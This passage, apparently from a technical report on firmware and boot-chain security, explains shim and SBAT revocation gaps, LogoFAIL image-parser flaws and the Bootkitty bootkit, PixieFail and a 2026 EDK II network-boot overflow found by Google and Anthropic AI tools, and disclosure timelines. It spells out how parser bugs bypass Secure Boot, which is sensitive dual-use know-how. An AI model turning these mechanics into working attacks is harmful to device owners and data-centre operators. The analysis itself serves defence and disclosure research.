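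The maintainers' argument is convincing for shim as it stands. Anyone able to write 65538 into the variable could just as easily write 2, and the highest minimum in the official list is 5. The truncation is still a defect, and Erazo proposed fixing it with a 32-bit variable. It would matter more in a system that let a less trusted party supply the number.

The same few lines of code return zero when they can't convert text to a number. This is safe when the unreadable number belongs to a program, because zero is below any real minimum and shim refuses to load the program. But if the minimum itself is unreadable, it becomes zero and every program passes. A comment in the code mentions only the program's number. Exploiting this would again require control of the variable or a mistake in the official list.

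The exchange also showed how slow revocation is. The private list Erazo used allows at most 14 days of secrecy, which Benatto noted would be too short for any flaw that required revocation, because reviewers and Microsoft have to approve many new shims.

### Eleven forgotten shims

Shim enforces SBAT, but versions before 15.3 do not support it. An attacker can therefore bypass SBAT by booting the machine with an old shim, unless the dbx blocks that shim. In *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026), Martin Smolár of the security company ESET identified eleven Microsoft-signed shims that made this possible, all version 0.9 or earlier.

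CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists shims from old releases of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS and Oracle Linux, and from disk-wiping software, PC diagnostic tools and the system that Finland's Matriculation Examination Board used for school exams. AMI, which supplies firmware to computer manufacturers, said its products contained none of these shims but that machines built on its firmware could load them.

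Each shim trusts other programs, from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred, dated between 2013 and 2025. ESET demonstrated the danger with the Oracle Linux shim, which accepts a copy of GRUB from Oracle Linux 7.1 that has a flaw from 2015, CVE-2015-5281. That copy includes commands for loading unsigned code, which a GRUB signed for Secure Boot should not offer. The attack involves no memory corruption because the old GRUB executes those commands normally.

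The old shims also lack protections that owners may be relying on:

| Protection | Versions without it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own list of refused keys | Before 0.9 | Shim accepts programs signed with a key that the owner has withdrawn |
| SBAT | Before 15.3 | Shim accepts copies of GRUB below the stored minimum |
| Consistent reading of a signature's length | 0.9 and earlier | Shim can overlook a revoked certificate |

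The last of these, CVE-2026-10797, is another parser flaw. A signed UEFI program records the length of its signature in two places. The old shims used one value to verify the signature and the other to check whether its certificate had been revoked. An attacker could alter the second value so that the revocation check read meaningless data while the signature still passed. Like the Android Master Key bugs, the flaw arose because two pieces of code read the same file differently. It did not affect revocation by hash, and it worked only for programs signed with a certificate built into the shim. The shim project had fixed it about ten years earlier and described it in the change log, but nobody gave it a CVE number until ESET's report.

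The Microsoft certificate behind all eleven signatures expired on 27 June 2026, but this had no effect because Secure Boot ignores the expiry date. As long as the certificate stays on the list of acceptable signers, the firmware accepts anything validly signed with it that the dbx does not block. If Secure Boot had enforced the date, machines whose shim had only the old signature would have stopped booting that day.

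Microsoft therefore had to revoke the shims by hash. ESET reported them to CERT/CC on 16 February 2026. The participants planned to publish on 19 May, then postponed to 9 June, when Microsoft added the eleven hashes to the dbx. The process from report to revocation took sixteen weeks, about as long as the preparation for BootHole, although the hashes occupy only 352 bytes. Windows machines should receive the update automatically, and Linux users can get it through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service.

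There may be more such shims. Since 2017, volunteers have reviewed new shims in a public repository before Microsoft signs them, but there is no complete record of those signed earlier. ESET says nobody can reliably tell how many are still trusted.

### What revocation needs from the device

The two mechanisms need different things from a machine:

| | dbx | SBAT |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Room for every new entry | A few lines of text, which later minimums replace |
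| Program that enforces it | Firmware | Shim 15.3 or later |
| Source of updates | Microsoft or the manufacturer, through the operating system or new firmware | A newer shim or an operating system update |
| What the owner must update first | Bootloaders and recovery disks | Bootloaders and recovery disks |

SBAT still needs the dbx, because only the dbx can block a shim that predates SBAT. Neither can repair a flaw in a boot ROM, which runs before either is checked.

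Both also depend on the owner wanting the flawed program gone. An owner can decline the updates. If an owner with access to the firmware settings turns off Secure Boot and starts the machine, shim 16.1 by default resets the stored minimums to their original state, which revokes nothing. When Secure Boot is on again, shim restores only the minimums built into that copy. Eclypsium recommended testing the firmware's factory reset as a way to recover from a faulty revocation, and an owner could try the same reset to get the old list back.

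Most PC owners have no reason to avoid the revocation of a flawed bootloader, since it protects them from attackers. The operator of an AI chip under a restrictive policy might well have a reason, so a revocation that needed the operator's cooperation would offer little protection.

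## LogoFAIL: image parsers in UEFI firmware

The dbx and SBAT can block a flawed program on a disk, but only new firmware from the device's manufacturer can remove a flawed parser from the firmware. In 2023 the firmware security company Binarly announced LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the code that PC firmware uses to display a logo at start-up. Binarly found the flawed code in devices from ten manufacturers.

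### The 2009 attack on Intel's firmware

The danger had been known for fourteen years before LogoFAIL. Wojtczuk and Tereshkin presented *Attacking Intel® BIOS* at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in July 2009, showing how they had used a picture to replace the firmware of an Intel motherboard.

The Intel board accepted only signed firmware updates and, early in each start-up, locked its flash chip against writing. Update programs in Windows therefore only scheduled an update, and the firmware installed it during the next start-up, before applying the locks. Code that runs this early normally reads nothing that an attacker can supply, but the firmware's updater had to read the update.

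The signature covered the code in the update but not the logo, because Intel let computer makers insert their own. When the parser calculated how much memory the logo needed, it made the same 32-bit error as in the earlier picture example. Wojtczuk and Tereshkin described a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high:

65,536 × 65,537 × 4 = 2^34 + 2^18 = 17,180,131,328 bytes

Only the 2^18 survives in 32 bits, so the parser would reserve 256 kB and then try to write 16 GB.

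With a more carefully crafted image, the researchers took control of the firmware while the flash chip was still writable. The attack needed two restarts and no physical access to the machine. It was specific to one firmware version and memory layout, which limited its use by criminals. The faulty multiplication was in the open-source reference code for UEFI.

### More formats than a logo needs

The 2009 attack used an image in BMP, a simple format with little or no compression. Binarly's *The Far-Reaching Consequences of LogoFAIL* (2023) reports that the company knew of no other public research on firmware image parsers since then, though their number had grown significantly.

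AMI, Insyde and Phoenix write much of the firmware that PC manufacturers adapt for their own models. Insyde's firmware usually had parsers for BMP, GIF, JPEG, PNG, PCX and TGA images, while Phoenix's usually had parsers for BMP, GIF and JPEG. AMI's parsers varied by customer, from BMP alone on Dell machines to BMP, GIF, JPEG and PNG on Lenovo machines. PCX is so little used today that Binarly had trouble finding sample files to test with.

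A computer needs to support only one image format to show a logo. In *LogoFAIL firmware attack (with link to Insyde's security advisory)*, a discussion on laptop maker Framework's user forum, one owner reported that the logos on a 12th-generation model were all PNG files, although Insyde's firmware included parsers for all the formats.

The extra parsers matter if an attacker can choose which one runs. On Lenovo machines with Insyde firmware, a stored setting gives the logo's format, and Binarly showed it could change the logo settings and display its own picture at start-up. On Lenovo machines with Phoenix firmware, the parser recognises the format from the file itself. In both cases, an attacker can pick the format with the weakest parser.

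### What Binarly tested and found

The project began as a small one, "just for fun", on Lenovo devices with firmware from all three companies. The researchers first used static analysis to find each image parser and trace where its images came from. They then fuzzed each parser in an emulated environment outside its device, according to Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* (2023).

The first crashes came within seconds. Some parsers even crashed on ordinary images from the internet. There were soon hundreds of crashes, too many to sort by hand, and the team extended its analysis software to group those with the same cause. This left 29 distinct flaws, of which Binarly judged 15 exploitable, meaning that an attacker could probably use them to run code. The table gives the number of flaws, with the exploitable ones in brackets:

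| Format | AMI | Insyde | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMP | 1 (0) | 3 (2) | 3 (1) |
| GIF | 2 (2) | 4 (2) | 2 (1) |
| JPEG | 3 (2) | 3 (0) | Not counted |
| PNG | 6 (4) | 0 | No parser |
| PCX | No parser | 1 (0) | No parser |
| TGA | No parser | 1 (1) | No parser |
| Total | 12 (8) | 12 (5) | 5 (2) |

The count omits Phoenix's JPEG parser, where the company's Lenovo advisory lists 18 more flaws. Insyde's PNG parser was the only one tested that did not crash. It was based on an open-source project that Binarly thinks others had probably tested well.

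Many of the flaws arose because the parser did not check a number in the file. *LogoFAIL*, by Pagani, Matrosov and colleagues, describes an AMI JPEG parser that had room for four decompression tables but never checked how many the file contained. AMI's PNG parser had the same mistake as the 2009 case. It doubled the image's width to calculate how much memory to reserve, so with a width of 2,147,484,160 the result wrapped around to 1,024 bytes.

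Binarly concluded that neither the firmware companies nor the device makers had ever tested these parsers. The evidence can't rule out every kind of test, but it suggests that these companies never fuzzed the parsers, because even a minute of fuzzing would very likely have exposed the crashes.

The researchers developed only one of the 15 flaws into a full attack, so calling most of them "exploitable" was a judgement. The attack used the PNG flaw on a Lenovo ThinkCentre M70s Gen 2 desktop with firmware from June 2023. Secure Boot was on, as was Intel Boot Guard, which verifies firmware using a key fixed in the hardware. Starting from Windows with administrator rights, the researchers stored a malformed image and restarted the machine. Their code then ran in the firmware's driver phase and created a file on the Windows disk. The firmware had none of the usual defences against memory corruption,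 but the researchers still had to develop a new technique to get from the overflow to running code.

### A picture with no height

One of Insyde's flaws, which the Bootkitty malware later exploited, was in the parser for compressed BMP files. These files store a run of identical pixels as a count and a colour. Binarly had not seen support for this compression in any other firmware's BMP parser.

A BMP file normally stores the bottom row of the picture first. Insyde's parser therefore started at the end of its buffer and worked back towards the beginning, calculating where each row started as:

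start = width × (height − row − 1)

Take a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high. Row 0, the first in the file, starts at 800 × (600 − 0 − 1) = 479,200 pixels into the buffer, which is the correct place for the last line of the picture. If the file gives a height of zero, the same formula produces:

800 × (0 − 0 − 1) = −800

Each pixel takes 4 bytes, so the parser starts writing 3,200 bytes before the buffer. The attacker controls how far back the write lands by choosing the image's width, and what the parser writes there by choosing the colours. Binarly's *Memory Corruption vulnerability in DXE driver* gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2, the same as BootHole.

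MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-40238*, attributes this to an "integer signedness error", a mix-up between numbers that can be negative and numbers that can't. The parser kept the height in a 64-bit variable that can't hold negative numbers, so the subtraction wrapped around to 2^64 − 1 instead of giving −1. When the parser multiplied this by the width and added the product to the buffer's address, the total wrapped around again, giving an address below the buffer.

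A second mistake let the write happen. The parser continued as long as the row number was less than or equal to the height, so row 0 passed the test even when the height was 0. If the test had required the row number to be less than the height, the parser would have drawn no rows.

When Binarly put a malformed BMP logo on a Lenovo laptop, the parser tried to write to an unmapped address, and the laptop no longer started. Holding down the power button, as Lenovo recommends, did not help. The team found that they could recover the laptop by connecting its drive to another computer and deleting the logo, or by rewriting the flash chip. A malformed logo can therefore disable a computer even if it doesn't let the attacker run code.

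### Why the signatures did not help

Firmware normally reads its logo from the flash chip. If Boot Guard or AMD's equivalent covers that part of the chip, an attacker can't replace the picture without the manufacturer's private key. But many manufacturers let customers use their own logo, and a customer can't sign a picture with the manufacturer's key. The manufacturers therefore had the firmware read the logo from somewhere it did not verify:

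| Location of the customer's logo | What an attacker has to change |
|---|---|
| A fixed file name on the EFI system partition, the part of the disk that holds bootloaders | The file |
| A file on that partition whose name is in a stored firmware setting | The file and the setting |
| A stored firmware setting, in compressed form | The setting |
| An unsigned part of a firmware update | The update, which the attacker then installs |

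The last of these is the route from 2009, which Binarly's *Multiple vulnerabilities in image parsing functions can be exploited by an attacker* (2024) describes on another Intel product, the NUC M15 laptop.

Lenovo's firmware made one check on customers' logos. It compared a CRC32 checksum of the file with a stored value. In Phoenix's version, the checksum covered only the first 512 bytes. This check detects accidental damage, but CRC32 uses no secret key, so an attacker who can change both the picture and the stored value can make them match.

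Like BootHole, LogoFAIL generally requires administrator rights. But in LogoFAIL, the flawed program is already in the firmware and has passed its signature check. The attacker adds only a picture, which Secure Boot does not examine because it is not a program. CERT/CC's *Image files in UEFI can be abused to modify boot behavior* lists turning off Secure Boot and infecting the operating system among the possible results.

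### How many devices could an attacker use?

Dell's machines had flawed parsers too, but Dell did not let customers change the logo and kept it in a region that Boot Guard verified. Even an attacker who opened the case and rewrote the flash chip could not replace the picture. Binarly counted the devices with a flawed parser separately from those it considered exploitable:

| Manufacturer | Devices checked | With a flawed parser | Exploitable |
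|---|---|---|---|
| Acer | 2,218 | 614 | 139 |
| Dell | 1,420 | 526 | 0 |
| Fujitsu | 549 | 347 | 0 |
| Gigabyte | 1,329 | 1,273 | 0 |
| HP | 3,312 | 940 | 0 |
| Intel | 132 | 72 | 51 |
| Lenovo | 1,707 | 421 | 241 |
| MSI | 614 | 612 | 0 |
| Samsung | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| Supermicro | 5,382 | 4,225 | 0 |
| Total | 16,709 | 9,040 | 431 |

More than half the devices had a flawed parser, but fewer than 3% were exploitable, and these came from only three manufacturers.

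Early publicity mostly reflected the larger number. Binarly estimated that LogoFAIL affected almost any device with firmware from the three companies "in one way or another", and the news site Ars Technica reported in its headline that just about every Windows and Linux device was vulnerable. Its article, which Schneier quoted in *New Windows/Linux Firmware Attack*, based this claim on the companies involved in the disclosure, which made up nearly the whole industry.

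domdfcoding (2023) opened the LWN thread *Just about every Windows and Linux device vulnerable to new LogoFAIL firmware* by asking whether the attack really worked from within the operating system, since changing the logo on their own PC meant modifying a firmware update file. Other readers pointed to Binarly's table and questioned how three manufacturers could account for nearly every device.

The readers were right about the headline, although 431 may be too low. Binarly also describes attacks that work wherever the logo is outside the verified region, either through a modified update or, with physical access, through the flash chip. One reader noted that the physical route could lengthen the list considerably. The flawed parsers on the other machines still needed fixing, because an unreachable flaw would become exploitable if the manufacturer added a custom-logo feature in a later update.

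Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether erasing the disk would remove an infection. Erasing it removes a picture stored there, but not any changes the attacker's code has made to the flash chip.

### Uneven repairs

Binarly told Lenovo about the BMP flaw on 21 June 2023 and CERT/CC on 10 July. Publication followed on 6 December, 24 weeks after the first report. Phoenix Technologies' *How UEFI Security Vulnerabilities Are Fixed* quotes a statement, which it attributes to Binarly, that Phoenix was the only firmware company to have properly fixed the problem by that date. Phoenix had an obvious interest in repeating this, but it also explains that its fix was only a first step, because it had to send new firmware to its customers, who then needed time to get it onto their users' devices.

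Tom's Hardware's *AMD motherboard partners start rolling out BIOS updates with LogoFAIL bugfix* describes the same delay on desktop computers. AMD had added a fix to its part of the firmware a few months earlier, but Gigabyte, Asus and MSI were only beginning to release updates with it, and boards with AMD's X670 chipset had not yet received one.

The dates also varied between models from the same manufacturer. Users on Framework's forum compared release notes and found a fix for the 12th-generation Intel laptop and one AMD model, but no mention of LogoFAIL in the notes for several others. The 12th-generation fix was at first only a test version, which owners could not install through the usual Linux update service. One user later reported that the fix was incomplete.

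Binarly reviewed the industry's progress in June 2024, six months after publication. *LogoFAIL*, a page that collects the company's work on the subject, blames confusion in the firmware supply chain and "blind trust" in shared code, and reports that Binarly's scanner was still detecting unfixed devices every day. Binarly sells the scanner, but the release notes and forum reports also suggest that devices remained unfixed.

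### Bootkitty

In November 2024 ESET published an analysis of Bootkitty, the first known UEFI bootkit for Linux. A bootkit is malware that starts before the operating system. Bootkitty carried its own certificate, which an ordinary machine with Secure Boot on would not accept, so at first it appeared to work only with Secure Boot off.

Binarly's *LogoFAIL exploited to deploy Bootkitty, the first UEFI bootkit for Linux* (2024) linked the bootkit to an image-parser exploit. Binarly's researchers found two images, logofail.bmp and logofail_fake.bmp, on an open server that held the malware. The fake was an ordinary 7.7 kB image, but logofail.bmp was 16 MB, contained program code and crashed Insyde's parser in Binarly's tests.

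Binarly's advisory on the zero-height flaw described a write before the buffer, where there was little worth overwriting. Bootkitty's picture exploited the same flaw but also used an instruction in the compressed format that skips to another part of the picture. The parser did not check where the skip ended, so the instruction could move the write forwards, past the end of the buffer and into the parser's own code.

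The code in the picture then added Bootkitty's certificate to shim's list of keys enrolled by the machine's owner. When shim checked the bootkit's signature, it found a matching certificate and started the bootkit. As with the certificate-injection flaw in Insyde's firmware, the signature check worked correctly but used a list that an attacker had changed. The code also restored the instructions it had overwritten, which removed the evidence from the parser.

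Binarly later confirmed that participants in Best of the Best, a South Korean training programme for security specialists, had developed Bootkitty, and it now considers the bootkit harmless. News of the discovery had suggested that criminals had begun to use LogoFAIL. Security Affairs' *BootKitty Linux UEFI bootkit spotted exploiting LogoFAIL flaws* notes that the bootkit worked on only a few systems, because it relied on particular code being at fixed positions. Bootkitty is therefore evidence that people outside Binarly could turn a published flaw into a working attack within a year, but not that anyone had used one against a victim.

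Insyde's patch stops the attack by checking the picture's height and width and the size of the buffer. Binarly searched its collection for Lenovo firmware that matched what Bootkitty expected. Most of the matching versions were out of date, and Lenovo had already released a fixed one. But for ten devices, the newest available firmware was still vulnerable almost a year after LogoFAIL was published.

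### One parser in hundreds of models

That collection has since grown to 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years. Matrosov and Pagani (2026) report in *Broken Trust* that it covers around 10,000 recent device models. About a quarter of these models had received no new firmware for two years, and the researchers consider them to be out of support. A flaw found in one of them now will probably not be fixed.

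The average number of vulnerabilities per firmware image is falling, but 98% of the firmware released in 2025 contained at least one of high severity. This percentage comes from a search for previously unreported flaws of several common types, such as code that trusts a memory address taken from a stored setting, so it does not measure how much firmware still has LogoFAIL. It also does not mean that attackers can take over 98% of new machines, because some flaws may be unreachable, like those in Dell's image parsers. It does suggest that fixing the well-known flaws has left many similar ones in place. Researchers also have a lot of code to search. The team measured one laptop's UEFI firmware at 7.1 million lines when converted back to C, slightly more than a standard build of the Linux kernel.

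Many models are affected because manufacturers share code. According to CERT/CC, a manufacturer may compile a shared image library from source, license it and modify it, or receive it as a finished program. When Insyde corrects its BMP parser, each manufacturer has to add the correction to its own version of the firmware, then build, test and release an update for each model. Owners then have to install the update.

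Attackers benefit from the same sharing. Binarly found that two compiled versions of Insyde's BMP parser met one of Bootkitty's main technical requirements. Those two versions appeared in hundreds of firmware images for Acer, Fujitsu, HP and Lenovo devices. An attacker would still have to adapt the rest of the attack to how each manufacturer stores logos, but could reuse much of the work.

A later case involved four other high-severity flaws that researchers found in AMI's firmware. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *A new malware is infecting Gigabyte motherboards* describes these flaws rather than malware. AMI had released fixes months earlier, but dozens of Gigabyte motherboards still had the flaws. Many of those boards were no longer supported, so their owners would not receive the fixes.

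## Network boot: PixieFail and the 2026 EDK II overflow

BootHole and most LogoFAIL attacks require administrator rights on the target machine, but an attack on network-boot code may need only a connection to the same network. Many data-centre servers load their operating system from another computer, and their firmware must exchange packets with that computer before it has any program to verify.

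### Packets before signatures

Servers usually boot over a network through PXE, the Preboot Execution Environment, which Intel introduced in 1998 and which later became part of UEFI. A data centre may have thousands of machines that need the same operating system, and the French security company Quarkslab notes that a central copy makes them much easier to manage. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) adds that data centres use network boot to recover servers, and that many servers try it first every time they power on.

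A network boot goes roughly as follows:

1. The firmware has no network address yet, so it asks any DHCP server on the local network for one. DHCP is the protocol that hands out addresses.
2. A DHCP server replies with an address and a list of boot servers.
3. The firmware contacts a boot server and learns the name of the file to fetch.
4. It downloads that file, a small program, over a simple file-transfer protocol called TFTP.
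5. If Secure Boot is on, the firmware verifies the program's signature.
6. The program runs and fetches the rest of the operating system.

The first signature check comes at step 5. Until then, the firmware reads replies from machines whose identity it can't confirm, and any computer on the local network can answer the first request. An attacker who takes control of the firmware through one of those replies can act before the check happens.

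PXE originally used only a few protocols, simple enough to fit in a network card's firmware. In 2010 the UEFI specification added network boot over IPv6, which brought in several more protocols, including DNS to look up any boot servers listed by name. UEFI firmware now includes a full network stack that runs in the driver phase.

### PixieFail

On 16 January 2024 Quarkslab disclosed PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in NetworkPkg, EDK II's networking package. Most of them are on the IPv6 side (Openwall, 2024). Quarkslab called its inspection "cursory", so the nine are not a full count of the package's flaws.

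| What the firmware reads or generates | What went wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Address option in a DHCPv6 message | Subtraction from a length that was too small | Firmware reads past the end of the packet |
| Server identifier in a DHCPv6 message | No check on the stated length | Memory corruption |
| Server identifier from a proxy DHCPv6 server | No check that it fits in 1,024 bytes | Memory corruption |
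| DNS server option in a DHCPv6 message | Firmware always copies 16 bytes, even into a smaller buffer | Memory corruption |
| Redirect message | Firmware accepts an option that is cut off after one byte | Firmware reads past the end of the packet |
| Unknown option in an IPv6 header | Firmware accepts a length of zero | Machine never finishes booting |
| Padding option in an IPv6 header | Length calculation wraps around | Machine never finishes booting |
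| Starting numbers for TCP connections | Predictable values | Attacker can insert data into a connection |
| Random numbers | Weak generator | Attacker may predict values |

The first flaw in the table, CVE-2023-45229, shows how little it takes. A DHCPv6 server offers the firmware an address in an option that states its own length. The first 12 bytes of the contents are fixed fields, and further options may follow inside. The parser therefore subtracts 12 from the stated length to find how much space those inner options occupy. For an option of 40 bytes the answer is 28. But if the packet gives a length of 11:

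11 − 12 = −1, which a 16-bit unsigned variable stores as 65,535

The parser then searches memory well beyond the end of the packet for an inner option. Checking that the length was at least 12 would have prevented this.

The padding flaw is similar, but it keeps the parser in the same place. To skip padding, the parser adds the stated length plus 2 to its current position, which it stores in an 8-bit variable. If the stated length is 254, the parser adds 256, which wraps around and leaves the position unchanged, so it reads the same padding forever.

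*Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024), an advisory from TianoCore, the community that develops EDK II, scores the address-option flaw at 6.5, because it only reads memory, and the first server-identifier flaw at 8.3. It lists the February 2024 release as the first patched version. SecurityWeek reported that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had confirmed that AMI, Insyde, Intel and Phoenix were affected but did not know the status of many other vendors. CERT/CC recommended new firmware and suggested network restrictions to limit who could reach a booting machine.

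### An error message too large for its field

The PixieFail patches left a more serious flaw in the same package. CVE-2026-97631 is in the PXE driver's handling of ICMP errors, which are messages about problems with a computer's network traffic. The driver copies an incoming error message into a fixed-size field, which is 504 bytes according to *The Bug That Boots* (Hermes, 2026). The code miscalculates lengths as it copies, so an oversized message can corrupt memory beyond the field.

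EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) reports that the flaw affects network boot over IPv4 and IPv6. The attacker needs no password or login. TianoCore scored the flaw 9.5 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the CVSS severity scale but scored the PixieFail flaws on version 3.1, so the difference between the scores is not an exact measure of how much worse the new flaw is.

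An attacker can reliably cause a crash that stops the machine from booting, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Running code also requires knowledge of the target's firmware build. This makes it harder to attack many kinds of server at once, but it protects a data centre with thousands of identical machines less well, since knowing one build may be enough to attack them all. Even the crash could be disruptive if it hit many servers restarting after a power failure.

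The attacker also has to reach the machine during the short time it is booting from the network. In a well-run data centre, the attacker would probably need to have already taken over another computer on the internal network. The attack would then extend that control to other machines, at a level below their operating systems.

A server that never boots from the network never runs the faulty driver, so the headline of Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), taken from Ars Technica, overstates the exposure, as happened with LogoFAIL. But the code is widespread. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026) notes that AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all use EDK II, and that the flaw is also in Project Mu, Microsoft's variant of EDK II.

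### Eighteen years in the source code

Early coverage put the flaw's age at 16 years because developers carried the faulty code into the IPv6 part of the driver in November 2010. Google and Anthropic later traced the length calculation back to April 2008. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that since 2008 maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it.

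Several things probably helped the overflow go unnoticed. The code does calculate a length, so a reviewer skimming it could assume the field was safe, as with GRUB's tokenizer. Real error messages are usually short, so the driver would have worked correctly in everyday use. Fuzzing finds a flaw only when the inputs reach the faulty code, and this code runs only when an error message arrives during a network boot. A project could fuzz the DHCP parser for years without running this code.

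Revising code doesn't necessarily expose old flaws either. A developer adding IPv6 support to a working driver has to understand what the old code does, but has little reason to recalculate its lengths. Quarkslab's researchers examined the same package and did not report the flaw, although it had been in the IPv6 code for thirteen years by then.

NetworkPkg has also had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among the packages that needed one. The vacancy may have mattered after PixieFail, because nine flaws in one package were a good reason to review the rest of it, and nobody had that job. The companies that build products on EDK II could have supplied a maintainer, but each could also leave the work to the others. The vacancy can't explain the first fifteen years, when the package had maintainers.

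### Two discoveries in four months

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 and published its analysis, *PXEcute*, in late November. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) followed on 30 November. The Hacker News compared the two:

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Found | May 2026 | Early September 2026 |
| Tool | A review pipeline built on Gemini models | An unreleased internal research model |
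| Method | The pipeline cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach them | The model read the source code, with no crash records or testing tools to guide it |
| Further work | Engineers built a lab attack that got past Secure Boot | The model wrote a fix, tests, patches for older versions and detection rules, which researchers then verified |

Google demonstrated that the flaw could be used to bypass Secure Boot. The team's code altered the firmware's signature checks in memory, and the machine then started an unsigned operating system. Dan Holmes-Mitra, a Google engineer, wrote that it did so "without complaint" while Secure Boot was still enabled. If the team had only caused a crash, people could still have argued that the memory corruption was too hard to exploit.

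Anthropic's result is better evidence of how few resources it now takes to find such flaws, because the model had only the code, without a crash record to show roughly where to look. The model also did much of the work that maintainers normally do, which was useful because the package had no maintainers. Google's pipeline automates some of the sorting that experts did by hand when Microsoft used an AI assistant to review bootloaders.

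The two companies made their discoveries independently, but both were looking for serious flaws in widely used code, and EDK II's network stack was an obvious place to search after PixieFail. Attackers have the same reasons to look there.

### From the source fix to the server

TianoCore had a fix about five months after Google's discovery:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google found the flaw |
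| Early September | Anthropic found it |
| 15 October | The fix entered EDK II's source code |
| 22 October | TianoCore published its advisory |
| 11–13 November | Dates on the fixed firmware builds from HPE, a large server manufacturer |
| 30 November | Anthropic warned that the fix could take months to reach machines |

On 28 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* that patch code was available, while Hermes wrote the same day that the advisory still read "not patched". Both could be right, since a project can merge a fix into its source code before it has a finished release to list. Server owners cannot tell from either status whether new firmware exists for their model.

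AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) gives the dates of HPE's builds, which came 27 to 29 days after the source fix. That is quick compared with the response to LogoFAIL. Supermicro, another large server maker, is among the companies working with Anthropic on the fix. Installing the new firmware generally requires restarting each server.

At the start of December, most servers were still waiting for an update. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) recorded no known attacks but mentioned reports of exploit code in three public repositories. Owners who can't update yet can turn off network boot on servers that don't need it. Servers that do need it can boot over a separate, restricted network, but this works only as long as the attacker has no access to that network.

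### How long a flaw can stay secret

Security researchers normally report a flaw to the developer privately and publish it later, so that users can get a fix before attackers learn of it. This arrangement, called an embargo, relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime.

The value of an embargo depends heavily on how often others find the same flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone else has a 1% chance of discovering it in any given month. Over five months, the chance is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. If the monthly chance is 10%, the five-month chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. At that higher rate, the delay is much more likely to leave users exposed to someone who has found the flaw and kept quiet about it.

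Nobody can calculate the real rate from the EDK II case, since one rediscovery is only one data point, and flaws that nobody rediscovers attract no headlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figures. It was confident enough to shorten its deadlines, which Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, sets side by side with the old ones. The new deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027:

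| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high or critical flaw after reporting it | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |

These limits would have been tight for CVE-2026-97631. The model found it in early September, so a 30-day limit would have ended in early October, before the fix was in the source code. Anthropic published its account 46 days after the fix, in line with the old 45-day wait. A 30-day wait would have ended on 14 November, the day after the date on the last of HPE's builds, when hardly any owners could have installed one. But Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to deploy, and server firmware fits that description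 well.

The number of reports is a further difficulty. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers of various projects, and the projects had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Many of the others may be recent, and some may be false alarms, but the gap suggests that maintainers now receive reports faster than they can deal with them.

Embargoes also fail for ordinary human reasons. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, counted at least two broken embargoes in one week of October. Details of one flaw appeared on a public forum a day early, and a batch of Linux kernel bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. ThreatRoundup says the EDK II flaw also leaked, though The Hacker News mentions only TianoCore's advisory.

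Because EDK II is open source, anyone could read the 15 October fix and work out the flaw nearly four weeks before the date on HPE's first fixed build. Manufacturers could shorten that gap by preparing their updates in private and releasing them together with the source fix, as the Linux distributions did for BootHole. But that requires a longer embargo, which is harder to justify if another AI model may find the flaw in the meantime. An early warning without technical details would at least let owners turn off network boot while they wait for an update.

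## Certificate parsers in boot ROMs and trusted firmware

Server owners can eventually remove the EDK II flaw by installing new firmware, but nobody can replace the boot ROM in a finished chip, so a parser flaw there lasts as long as the chip does. Boot ROMs contain far fewer parsers than UEFI firmware because they load little more than the next program. But many have to read certificates to find out whose key signed that program.

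### How DER stores a value

A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to its holder. The usual format, X.509, uses ASN.1, a notation for describing data structures. According to Let's Encrypt's *A Warm Welcome to ASN.1 and DER*, ASN.1 dates to 1984 and certificates to 1988, so ASN.1 had the advantage of being available when certificates were introduced.

ASN.1 describes which fields a file has, and a separate set of rules turns them into bytes. The Basic Encoding Rules (BER) often allow several ways to write the same value. DER, the strict version used for certificates, allows only one. Both store each item as a tag that gives its type, then a length, then the contents. A certificate might contain the bytes 30 82 01 22, written here in hexadecimal:

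| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 30 | This item is a sequence, a group of further items |
| 82 | The next two bytes hold the length |
| 01 22 | The length is 1 × 256 + 34 = 290 bytes |

DER encodes a length of up to 127 in a single byte. For longer lengths, the first byte gives the number of length bytes that follow, up to 126. A DER length can therefore be far larger than a boot ROM's 32-bit variable can hold.

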